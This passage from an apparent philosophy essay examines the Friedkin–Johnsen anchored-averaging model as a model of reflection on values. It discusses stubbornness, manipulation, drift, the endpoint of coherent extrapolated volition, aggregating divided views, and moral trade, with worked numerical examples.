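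Experiments on social influence in general have had conflicting results. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment by Lorenz and others in which even mild influence made the group less wise by reducing the diversity of its estimates. They also cite one by Becker and others in which the group became more accurate even as its estimates grew more alike. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue that the question of whether influence helps or harms is ill-defined, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

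Ristache and colleagues ran the Friedkin–Johnsen model on a network of Twitter users discussing the war in Ukraine. Changing the stubbornness of 50 users raised the error by up to 208% or lowered it by up to 51%, depending on which users they chose and how they changed it. They measured error as the average squared distance between users' final opinions and the group's average initial opinion, which they assumed was an unbiased estimate of the truth. If the users shared a bias from the start, final opinions closer to that average could be further from the truth.

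## Should reflection on values be modelled as anchored averaging?

Anchoring might be easier to defend for values than for beliefs about a shared fact. Someone who keeps returning to her first guess about a restaurant bill is probably making herself less accurate. But if no set of basic values is correct for everyone, she can't be inaccurate about her values in the same way, and she might have good reason to stay close to them because they are hers. Whether anchored averaging is a sensible model of reflection on values depends first on what its parts would represent.

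### People, intuitions or advisers

In a group, the members of the network are people, and each opinion could be a number from 0 to 1, such as how much an animal's suffering counts compared with the same suffering in a human. The anchor is the number a person would give before any reflection.

The members could also be parts of one mind. Suppose Ana has an intuition that animals count for 0.1, accepts a principle that implies 0.7, and imagines a wise friend who starts at 0.4. Each of the three gives all the current opinions equal weight. The intuition has a stubbornness of 0.5, the principle has 0.2 and the friend has 0. Their opinions settle at 0.19, 0.36 and 0.27 respectively.

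This resembles what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together, except that Ana's still don't fit together. Members of a group can keep three different opinions, but Ana has to decide what to eat, so the model needs another rule to turn the three numbers into one. It's also unclear how anyone would measure the weights. Friedkin could ask people how much the others had influenced them, but Ana can't ask her intuition how much her principle influenced it.

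Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, imagines a setting somewhere between a group and a single mind. A person reflects in a comfortable place with an AI adviser and can run simulations in which copies of herself live different lives and report what they learned. She can treat their reports as advice, which averaging could represent. If she instead lets one copy choose her values, perhaps because its experiences are too hard to put into words, that copy gets all the weight in the network.

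A mixture of values can also last within one person without an anchor. *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Liu, 2026) studies an economic model in which a person chooses her own next worldview. She judges future actions partly by the worldview she will hold then and partly by her current one, which has weight λ (not the λ used for susceptibility). In one example, she starts with an equal mixture of two worldviews. Each has a favourite action, worth 1 by its own standards and −3 by the other's, and both value a compromise action at 0. If she converts fully to one worldview, her future self will value its favourite action at 1, but her present self values it at −1, the average of 1 and −3. Converting is therefore worth (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ to her overall. If λ is above 1/2, this is negative, so she keeps the compromise forever.

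Liu's person is loyal to her current mixture of worldviews, which is closer to re-anchoring than to a fixed anchor. The result also depends on both worldviews valuing the compromise equally. If each action has a single worldview that values it most, every equilibrium of the kind Liu studies ends in one pure worldview.

### Thinking without anyone to listen to

In the model, a person alone always ends up at her anchor, so a thousand years of solitary thought about animals would leave her with the view she started with. Reflection on values includes thinking, learning and hearing others, but the model covers only the last.

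Splitting Ana into an intuition, a principle and an imagined friend lets the model represent her reflecting alone, but her conclusions still can't leave the range of the starting opinions. A new argument could move her outside that range if it were added to the network as an extra member with an opinion of 0.8. But someone outside the model would have to decide when the argument appears and how much weight it deserves, which is most of what we want a theory of reflection to explain.

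### What the numbers measure

Averaging assumes that equal distances on a scale mean the same thing everywhere. Carpentras, Dinkelberg and Quayle (2020), in *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models*, point out that psychological data rarely meet the requirements for such a scale. Most opinion scales only put people in order, so squaring every number would give an equally valid scale but different averages.

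When people average their values, the result depends on the scale they use. Suppose Ana thinks a chicken's suffering counts for 0.01 of a human's and Ben thinks it counts for 1. The average is about 0.5. If they instead say how many chickens count as much as one human, Ana says 100 and Ben says 1. The average is then 50.5, so a chicken counts for about 0.02. If they average the logarithms, a chicken counts for 0.1. Ana and Ben have the same values in all three cases, and nothing about those values shows which compromise is right. An anchor has the same problem, since its pull is proportional to distance on the chosen scale.

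Some quantities have a natural scale, such as the share of a charity's budget to spend abroad. But the share a person favours depends on their beliefs about facts as well as their values. Ana and Ben could agree on 56% while disagreeing about whom they most want to help, if they also disagree about what the money would achieve.

The scales of different values also have to be comparable. Liu notes that adding the same amount to every payoff under one worldview can change which worldview the person chooses, without changing how that worldview ranks the actions. So treating the compromise as equally good under both worldviews is a substantive assumption about values.

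### When averaging breaks the links between judgements

Probabilities have a common scale, but averaging several linked ones can cause another problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a probability that fish feel pain and a probability that promises to the dead are binding. Both think the two claims are independent, so each multiplies the probabilities to get the chance that both are true.

| | Fish feel pain | Promises to the dead bind | Both |
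|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

If the claims were still independent after averaging, the confidence that both are true would be 0.25. Because it is 0.41, someone who adopts the average and then learns that fish feel pain should raise her confidence about promises from 0.5 to 0.82, even though neither Ana nor Ben thought that fish were relevant to promises. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, credits this observation to Laddaga and to Lehrer and Wagner. Lehrer and Wagner also argued that mutual respect requires people to keep averaging.

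Adding anchors doesn't make averaging preserve independence between claims. If Ana and Ben each have a stubbornness of 0.5 and give the other half of their weight to each other, Ana settles at a probability of 0.63 for each claim and 0.54 for both. If she still treated the claims as independent, her probability for both would be 0.40.

The new link is sometimes justified. If Ana or Ben might be the better judge of everything, learning that Ana was right about fish is some reason to trust her about promises. But averaging creates the link even when their skill on one question is no evidence of their skill on the other.

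The order of learning and averaging also matters. If both learn that fish feel pain before they average, their probabilities for promises are still 0.9 and 0.1, and they agree on 0.5. If they average first and then learn this, they end at 0.82. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) notes that researchers have often rejected linear averaging because of such failures, though it defends the method for its own setting, in which people have learned their probabilities.

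Geometric pooling keeps the claims independent here. It multiplies people's probabilities for each combination of claims, takes a root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.5 for each claim and 0.25 for both together. But as Pettigrew says, it lacks some properties that linear averaging has. With linear averaging, for instance, the group's probability for a claim depends only on its members' probabilities for that claim. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single method is right for every purpose. So even if reflection does involve pooling, we would need a separate argument that the pooling should be linear.

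### Protection from manipulation and drift

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote in March 2018 that if he could design his own values, he would leave some room for moral progress but stop them from straying too far from where they began. *Values determined by “stopping” properties* explains the worry behind this. Many proposals for working out what people really value let a process of change run until the person no longer wants to change. This condition applies only to the end state, so it doesn't rule out any destination. Lotus-eaters, who live in a drowsy pleasure they don't want to leave, would meet it.

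Armstrong considers three remedies. The first is to penalise the process for straying far from its starting point. The second is to prevent anyone from steering it, but he thinks that alone would just replace manipulation with a random walk. The third is to ban methods such as coercion. He is sceptical of this because coercion is hard to define and a powerful AI might change someone's core values through ordinary conversation.

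An anchor acts much like the penalty, and on the cost interpretation the term s_i(x_i − u_i)² is exactly such a penalty. Suppose random events shift a person's opinion by about 1 point per round on a 100-point scale. Without an anchor, the opinion will typically be about 20 points from its start after 400 rounds. If the person has a stubbornness of 0.1 and no one else influences them, the opinion typically stays within about 2.3 points of its start, however long the shifts continue. If someone instead pushes the opinion by 1 point in the same direction every round, the anchor stops it 10 points away.

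An anchor protects less well against someone who controls what a person hears. If Ana has an anchor of 0 and a stubbornness of 0.2, and gives the rest of her weight to a propagandist at 1, she ends up at 0.8. An anchor also doesn't protect against manipulation that happened before reflection began, because the manipulated values are already part of the anchor.

### Keeping the endpoint one's own

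Gloor places ways of reflecting on a spectrum. People at the conservative end guard some of their opinions against change, turning them into convictions. People at the open-minded end learn as much as they can without yet committing to anything. Gloor thinks that both extremes are a bad idea for nearly everyone, and that no single point between them is best for all.

One of his arguments against too much openness is that nobody can set up a process of reflection without making judgements about whom to talk to, whether to enhance their own mind and when to stop. Someone qualified to make those judgements before reflecting may be just as qualified to hold some moral convictions already, since most people have thought more about cruelty than about designing a series of simulations.

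The other argument is that reflection has traps. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people give up all their other values to eat more of it. To them, this might feel like being persuaded by a candy-centred morality. An outsider would suspect something had gone wrong, and a person who had guarded her other values might have avoided the trap.

These arguments support some attachment to present values, but Gloor's convictions work differently from anchors. People have convictions about some issues and not others, and late in reflection they can become convinced of views they didn't start with. Open-minded reflection also has to become more conservative as it nears its end, or it would never produce an answer. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person's stubbornness stays constant and always ties them to their initial opinions.

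The case for convictions also depends on whether there are moral facts. Gloor thinks there probably aren't, or at least none that settle every important question, so at some point people have to choose what to value. If there were such facts, he says, the right time to form a conviction would be when one knew enough to see the answer. An anchor would then just be a source of error for anyone who started out wrong. Armstrong is wary even then, because some moral realists expect the true morality to horrify us. He thinks we should be able to tell now that a good destination is at least acceptable.

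### Cohen's conservatism

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) discusses Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person treats the statue as a mere container for beauty.

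Cohen is writing about valuable things, such as statues and colleges, and a person's opinion about what matters isn't automatically one of them. So his view doesn't generally imply that she shouldn't trade her present values for slightly better ones. A love of her home town might be valuable in itself, and Cohen's view would then give her some reason to keep it, but it gives her no such reason to keep a prejudice.

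Cohen's view also protects what exists now, which Nebel raises as an objection. Suppose All Souls College, one of Cohen's favourite examples, admits undergraduates, becomes a Christian rock label and changes in other radical ways. If the changes could be reversed, a conservative would surely want to reverse them. But Cohen's principle gives a reason to preserve the new college, if it still has some value, and none to restore the old one. A fixed anchor does favour restoration, as Nebel's conservative would. Nebel's own solution bases reasons for preservation on concern for things that can be better or worse off, so it doesn't help much with opinions.

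### Bad values and arbitrary dates

A fixed anchor gives bad starting values permanent influence. Suppose ten people weigh all opinions equally and each has a stubbornness of 0.2. One starts out fully approving of slavery, at 1, and the other nine are fully opposed, at 0. The one settles at 0.28, and the nine, who had nothing to correct, settle at 0.08. Further discussion doesn't change these values. If all ten had started at 1, they would all have stayed there.

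Stability can be valuable. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says that very stable institutions could be catastrophic if they enforced badly chosen, inflexible values, but that humane values may also need some stability to survive. *A principled conservative impulse* points out that nobody can question everything at once, because there would be nothing left to judge by, and that past generations found many moral truths ridiculous. Together, these points support keeping most values fixed while examining a few, but not exempting the original values from examination forever.

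Someone also has to choose the date at which values count as original. Suppose Ana gave animals a weight of 0.9 when she was 5, 0.2 at 18 and 0.5 today. Her stubbornness is 0.5, and the other 0.5 of her influence weight goes to people who always give animals a weight of 0.4.

| Date of the anchor | Anchor | Where Ana settles |
|---|---|---|
| Age 5 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Age 18 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Today | 0.5 | 0.45 |

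Today seems the natural date for the anchor because Ana is deciding now, but she could give the same reason next year, and if the anchor's date moves with her, she is re-anchoring. *Choosing for changing selves I* raises a similar problem about whether people considering having a child or emigrating should decide by their present values or by the ones they'll have when they live with the results. A fixed anchor adds a third option, the values of a past self who isn't making the decision and won't live with the results.

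Appealing to the danger of drift doesn't settle the date either. *For the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* counts other people's values as progressing when they move toward ours and degenerating when they move away. By that standard, Ana's life so far has been mostly moral decline if we measure from her values at 5, but the change since she was 18 is progress if we measure from her values today.

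Good arguments should also change how much weight a person gives her initial opinion, but in the model that weight is fixed, as the example of the discredited source showed. Ana's old view that fish don't matter keeps its full weight even after she learns that fish can feel pain, and it gains no weight if she discovers that a persuasive speaker had been lying to her.

A defender could reply that the weight should stay fixed because manipulation works by making bad arguments look good. A rule that relaxes whenever an argument looks good offers no protection from a skilled manipulator, whereas a fixed weight doesn't depend on the judgement that the manipulator is trying to corrupt. That is an advantage, but the same weight limits how far Ana moves just as much when the argument is sound.

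### Three other ways to stay close to the start

Suppose Ana starts by giving animals a weight of 0.1 and promises an importance of 0.9. About animals, she listens to a friend with good arguments for 0.8. About promises, she listens to a con man who says 0.1. Neither of them ever moves, and she gives them all the weight that doesn't go to her anchors. Later both leave, and she is alone for a long time. The table compares plain averaging and a fixed anchor with three alternatives:

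- **A hard limit:** Ana has no anchor, but neither value may move more than 0.3 from its start.
- **Endorsed re-anchoring:** she has a stubbornness of 0.2 and moves an anchor only if she still approves of the change after hearing the best objections to it.
- **Stubbornness by value:** she has a stubbornness of 0 about animals and 0.9 about promises.

| Rule | Animals, while listening | Animals, later alone | Promises, while listening | Promises, later alone |
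|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fixed anchor, stubbornness 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Hard limit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Endorsed re-anchoring | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Stubbornness by value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The fixed anchor frees Ana from the con man's influence once he leaves, but it also erases everything she learned from her friend, so it is a poor norm for reflection. It is more useful for describing how people influence one another's stated values in a single discussion, and experiments with small groups give it some support there. Using it to predict years of reflection would require evidence that people return to their old values, and the canvassing trial suggests that they often don't.

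A hard limit could be a sensible norm for someone designing a process of reflection she doesn't fully trust, even though it doesn't plausibly describe anyone's psychology. With the limit, she knows in advance how bad the result can get. The drawback is that Ana can never give animals more than 0.4, however good her friend's arguments are.

The limit also needs a measure of distance between whole sets of values. One suggestion in the discussion under Armstrong's post is to measure how much worse the future would be, by a person's present values, if someone with the new values were in charge instead. This distance can depend on which set of values one starts from. It also depends on what is possible in the world, because two people who want different things may act alike if one option is much easier than the other.

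Endorsed re-anchoring best fits the idea that the endpoint should still be one's own. Ana's view of animals is 0.66 after the first discussion and 0.77 after the second, and it approaches 0.80 as she keeps approving of the change. She doesn't approve of what the con man did to her, so she recovers from it. As a norm, this seems the best of the three, provided that her approval is trustworthy. A better con man would win her approval too, as happens with the candy in Gloor's example. The rule also predicts very little by itself, because we would need to know in advance which changes Ana would endorse, and the model doesn't specify them.

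Stubbornness that differs by value is the most promising of the three for describing and predicting how values change. Researchers could measure how far each of a person's values moves in one discussion and how much of the change remains months later, then use the results to predict changes in the next discussion. Differing stubbornness also fits a comment under Armstrong's post from someone who cares strongly about reducing intense suffering, but wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced literature and democracy with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and suffered little. A single limit on total distance would treat both kinds of change alike.

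As a norm, anchored averaging works only if people are stubborn about the right values. If Ana had a stubbornness of 0.9 about animals and none about promises, she would resist her friend and believe the con man, ending up at 0.17 on animals and 0.10 on promises while listening to them.

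## What the equilibrium implies about the endpoint of reflection

If people's reflection on their values followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with fixed anchors, fixed weights and a group that meets the stability condition, we could work out a lot about their extrapolated endpoint. This endpoint is the set of values they would hold after this idealized reflection. But much of what we worked out would follow directly from the model's assumptions, so it would be only as believable as they are.

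### One endpoint, and small errors stay small

The group has exactly one endpoint, x* = Vu. This formula guarantees that changing every initial opinion by at most d changes each final opinion by at most d. If an AI used it to predict people's final opinions, its predictions would therefore be off by no more than its largest error about anyone's initial opinion, however long the discussion lasted.

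Critics of coherent extrapolated volition worry about the opposite. A person's mood when she hears an argument may affect whether she accepts it, which affects what she reads next, and eventually two nearly identical people could hold unrelated values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, makes a similar point with an analogy. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so the similarity of their values today is weak evidence that their values would still be similar after much more reflection.

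In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a small difference in starting opinions can't grow into a large one, because the model assumes that everyone averages with fixed weights, and such averaging can't enlarge the biggest difference. Under other rules, a small difference can grow. Suppose Ana has no anchor and listens only to people within 0.3 of her current opinion. Ben always says 0.2 and Carla always says 0.8. If Ana starts at 0.49, she hears only Ben and ends at 0.2. If she starts at 0.51, she hears only Carla and ends at 0.8. A difference of 0.02 has become 0.6. We therefore can't use the sensitivity bound to answer the critics unless we have separate evidence that reflection works by averaging with fixed weights.

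The bound also covers only errors in the anchors. Errors in the weights can matter much more when people are almost fully open. In the charity example, raising Ana's stubbornness from 0.001 to 0.002 moved the outcome by about 10 percentage points. More generally, suppose a group at equilibrium switches to new weights, and the largest change in anyone's opinion after one round is η. If everyone is at least slightly stubborn, no final opinion moves by more than η / s_min, where s_min is the lowest stubbornness under the new weights. For Ana and Ben, η is 0.036 points and s_min is 0.001, so the limit is 36 points. So very open people, whom many of us would consider good at reflecting, could have the least predictable endpoints.

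### Order-dependence and start-dependence

An endpoint is order-dependent if it varies with the order in which people encounter opinions or arguments, and start-dependent if it varies with their initial views. An endpoint can have either property without the other.

| Rule | Does the order matter? | Does the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, one person at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, everyone stubborn | No | Yes |
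| Believing whoever spoke last | Yes | No |
| Everyone does the same sum correctly | No | No |

The three people with anchors of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 and a stubbornness of 0.2 finish at 0.32, 0.38 and 0.50, regardless of who updates first. But discussion does not reduce an influence that everyone shares. If all three had grown up in a society that took animals more seriously, and each had started 0.1 higher, each would have finished exactly 0.1 higher.

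This is a problem for checking an extrapolation by repeating it. An AI could simulate the same discussion a thousand times in different orders and get the same answer each time. The answer would look robust even if it came entirely from the participants' upbringing. To test for that, the AI would have to vary the anchors too, and someone would have to decide which alternative upbringings to include.

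The order in which people hear arguments doesn't affect the endpoint in the model, but this relies on fixed weights. If we treat an argument as an extra member of the network, it has the same final effect whether it joins in round 1 or round 1,000, as long as people end up giving it the same weight. In practice, the first argument someone hears about a subject can affect how much she trusts the second, so her weights, and therefore her endpoint, can depend on the order.

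### No moral discovery

Every final opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinions, so nobody ends up outside their range. If everyone in a society initially gives slaves' interests a weight between 0 and 0.3, nobody will give them more than 0.3, however long the discussion lasts.

Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to include the kind of moral growth that this excludes. He hopes it would reach the point where people realise with horror that some ordinary modern practice is a crime, as slavery was. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Some people already object to these practices, and the model could describe how their objections spread. But he also lists living without "sandestins", magical servants from Jack Vance's fantasy novels, presumably to stand for wrongs that nobody today could name. The model can't produce an objection that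 nobody starts with.

On some questions, many people have no starting view. Forethought mentions digital minds that people might design to enjoy their servitude and never complain. In the past, mistreated groups often brought about moral progress by speaking up for themselves, but these minds wouldn't do so. In the model, people with no starting view would have no anchor, so they would end up with a mixture of the views of the few who started with one.

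In *A Signed Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Arbitrary Network Topologies*, Shrinate and Tripathy (2025) let opinions leave the starting range by allowing negative weights for people who distrust each other. The absolute values of each person's weights on current opinions sum to 1. Shrinate and Tripathy simulated this model on a network of 3,783 Bitcoin traders who had rated one another from −10 for distrust to 10 for trust. They changed the signs of three ratings, chose which traders were stubborn and drew random starting opinions between 0 and 1. Some of the final opinions fell outside that range.

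For example, suppose Ana has an anchor of 0.2 and a stubbornness of 0.5, and puts a weight of −0.5 on Ben, whose opinion is always 0.8. She ends at 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, which is below both of their starting views. She got there by reacting against Ben, without learning anything about the question, and she would still move away from his opinion if it became more accurate.

Her result also depends on where zero is on the scale. If we measure the same opinions from −1 to 1, Ana starts at −0.6 and Ben at 0.6, and the rule leaves Ana where she started, at −0.6, which is 0.2 on the old scale. A real discovery would need some input besides other people's opinions, such as a new argument or an experience that changed what she cared about.

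### Why it pays not to listen

In a fully mixed group, each anchor counts toward the average final opinion in proportion to its owner's stubbornness. If a person becomes more stubborn, the average moves toward her anchor and never past it. Suppose people know that an AI will act on this average. Then a person who cares only about the average should be as stubborn as possible, whatever the others do.

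Suppose three people have anchors of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 and stubbornness of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their average opinion at equilibrium is about 0.69. If the first person becomes wholly stubborn, the average falls to 0.30. If the other two also become wholly stubborn, it rises to 0.4, but then nobody is influenced by anyone else.

People who want to improve their own values, as well as influence the average, have a reason to stay open to persuasion. Pretending to be stubborn wouldn't work on an AI that knew someone's real dispositions. But a movement could gain influence by raising its children to be dogmatic, because their stubbornness would be real. Other people would be stubborn without trying to gain influence. Forethought suggests that people may accept only reflection that can't lead them away from a favoured belief, such as a religion or environmentalism, much as politicians choose advisers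 who already share their outlook.

Shrinate and Tripathy compare stubbornness to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. This arguably understates the problem, because a veto can only block a proposal, while a lone stubborn leader in an otherwise open group brings everyone else to the leader's view.

Yudkowsky discusses a related case in which Dennis thinks fairness means he should own the world, and objects that coherent extrapolated volition is unfair to him. Yudkowsky replies that even a completely selfish person should want a general rule of ignoring such claims if she can't put her own name in Dennis's place. The same argument counts against weighting people by stubbornness, since few of us could expect to be the most stubborn person in the world.

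But Yudkowsky's own proposal gives more weight to wishes that people hold strongly or have settled on philosophically. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, confused preference of 60%. That seems reasonable if strength reflects how much something matters to people. It is hard to measure this without also giving people more weight for refusing to listen.

### What agreement and disagreement reveal

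Agreement after very long reflection would not by itself show that people had found the right answer, because a single slightly stubborn person can bring an otherwise open group to his or her starting view. If that person favoured slavery, everyone would end up favouring it, only because that person was anchored to an initial opinion and the others were not.

One of Forethought's historical examples of pressure producing agreement is the Mormon Church, which practised polygamy until the US federal government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their agreement may be sincere, and polygamy may well be wrong, but if the pressure explains their agreement, that agreement is weak evidence that polygamy is wrong.

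Agreement would be more impressive if people reached the same view from very different starting points, no matter who was most stubborn. The model can't produce this, because when only one person is anchored to their initial opinion, the group converges on that opinion. Anchoring a different person would therefore change the result, unless everyone had agreed from the start.

Disagreement at the endpoint is just as hard to interpret. In the earlier example of four people in two camps, each with a stubbornness of 0.2, the gap between the camps grew from 40 points to about 52. If all four had listened to one another equally, it would have shrunk to 8, even with the same starting values and the same stubbornness. So before concluding that a remaining disagreement is fundamental, we would want to know how much of it would survive more contact. The disagreement may also come from beliefs about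 facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences.

People can also agree now despite deep differences, and two people who end at 0.62 on one scale may not agree about much else. As Forethought points out, health is useful for almost any goal, so someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences can both support better medicine. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people had few preferences left, and the second might think that was terrible. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which brains or computers would produce them most efficiently.

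### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky doesn't assume that extrapolated people will agree. He uses three measures to decide how far an AI should act on what they would want:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are. She might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is how much her wishes contradict themselves. She might not want a banana if she got one, but complain if she didn't.
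- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her present self. At a short distance she would readily agree, while at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

Extrapolated wishes cohere when those of many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement against them. Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

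Yudkowsky requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our incomprehensibly distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

These measures don't correspond neatly to the quantities in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If we know the anchors and weights exactly, each person has one predictable final opinion, so there is no spread even when people disagree with one another. Muddle is closer to what happens when Ana's intuition, principle and imagined friend settle on three different numbers. Distance differs from the size of the change from u_i to x_i*, since a person may easily understand a large change and be baffled by a small one.

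Yudkowsky treats all this as provisional. Later in the same document he says that his rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the AI's initial design. If changing the rules required a compromise, compromise could be almost impossible to get rid of later.

A comment in the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* also objects that coherence gets harder the further we extrapolate, and proposes finding humanity's shared wishes first and extrapolating those. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the order of these two steps matters a lot. If the three people with stubbornness of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 discuss first and then average their final opinions, the result is 0.69. If they average their anchors first, all three start at 0.4 and stay there. Averaging first removes the advantage of being stubborn, though in a richer model it could also lose what people would have learned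 separately.

### Three responses to a divided endpoint

The same three people end at 0.62, 0.65 and 0.79. Suppose each number is how much that person thinks an animal's suffering counts compared with the same suffering in a human. The person at 0.62 then supports preventing one unit of animal suffering if this causes less than 0.62 units of human suffering.

An AI that acts only where views cohere would adopt any policy with a cost below 0.62, since all three people support it. It would reject any policy with a cost above 0.79 and leave everything in between open. This avoids overruling anyone, but whether views cohere depends on who was stubborn. If everyone started with the same values but had a stubbornness of 0.2, the final opinions would be 0.32, 0.38 and 0.50. All three would then reject a policy with a cost of 0.55, which they all support when their final opinions are 0.62, 0.65 and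 0.79.

If a practice already harms animals, leaving the question open lets it continue. Yudkowsky's readiness to prevent things might be a reason to stop it, but someone could describe a ban as the intervention that needs more agreement.

Averaging gives 0.69, so it settles every case. But it puts 5/7 of the weight on the third person's anchor, and the result depends on the scale, as it did when Ana and Ben compared chickens with humans. The median, 0.65, gives the answer a majority would support in each case. It depends less on how extreme the third person's final opinion is, but that person has already pulled the median up from 0.3.

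Bargaining requires more information, including what happens if people fail to agree. Nash bargaining, a standard method, chooses the option that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. Suppose each person's loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and their own. The bargain is then about 0.67 if animals would count for nothing without an agreement, and about 0.73 if they would count fully.

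| Cost of the policy | Act only where views cohere | Average | Bargain, animals otherwise count for 0 | Bargain, animals otherwise count for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.68 | Leave open | Adopt | Reject | Adopt |
| 0.71 | Leave open | Reject | Reject | Adopt |
| 0.85 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

For a catastrophic and irreversible choice, acting only where views agree seems the safest of the three. But many choices can't wait for agreement, and bargaining lets people trade concessions across issues, which a single number can't represent. If the first two people care a great deal about old buildings and the third does not, they might accept 0.79 for animals in return for the third person's help with preservation. All three could prefer this to splitting the difference on both issues.

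### Trade when values don't converge

This kind of exchange, called moral trade, is central to Forethought's hopes for the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill start from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. One way to reach such a future is for most people to converge on the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely, whether or not there are moral facts.

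If there are moral facts, the correct view would probably seem strange to most people. They might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they wouldn't like what it required. If there are none, people have little reason to converge. They can differ in how much they trust their intuitions, how much they value simplicity in a theory, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Correcting factual mistakes and contradictions wouldn't remove these differences.

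The Friedkin–Johnsen model also predicts lasting disagreement, but it doesn't support Forethought's argument. Forethought worries that people's views will change a lot, in different directions. In the model, people disagree because they never fully give up their initial opinions, and no one's opinion can move outside the range the group started with. Evidence for one explanation would not be evidence for the other.

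Trade could produce a very good future even if only a minority held the right view. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a future that fits common-sense morality, while a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. Advanced AI might make such deals easier to find and enforce.

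Trade works well when people want different things, but much less well when several groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Groups with similar values may gain less from trading with each other than with groups whose values differ. For example, two people who think worship matters most but believe in different gods may find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with each other.

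Bargaining also rewards threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Bob is worse off than if she had never existed, whether or not he pays. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought says it hasn't investigated threats in much depth, so its optimism about trade depends on a problem it leaves largely open.

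The outcome also depends on who has power and when they bargain. If only a few people have power, the right view may not be represented among them. A majority could ban what a minority values most. In his summary of the essay, Will MacAskill compares this with the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider some of the best goods money can buy. He thinks trade is the most likely route to a near-best future, but his best guess is that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is only 5–10% of what it could be.

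If trade is the best hope, persistent disagreement has a benefit, because a minority can bargain for its values only if it still holds them. Suppose one person in a million starts at 1 and everyone else at 0, in a fully mixed group. If nobody is stubborn, the minority view practically disappears after one round. With a stubbornness of 0.2, its holder ends at 0.2, and only complete stubbornness would keep them at 1. Stubbornness would preserve a terrible view equally well, and might give its holder a reason to make threats.
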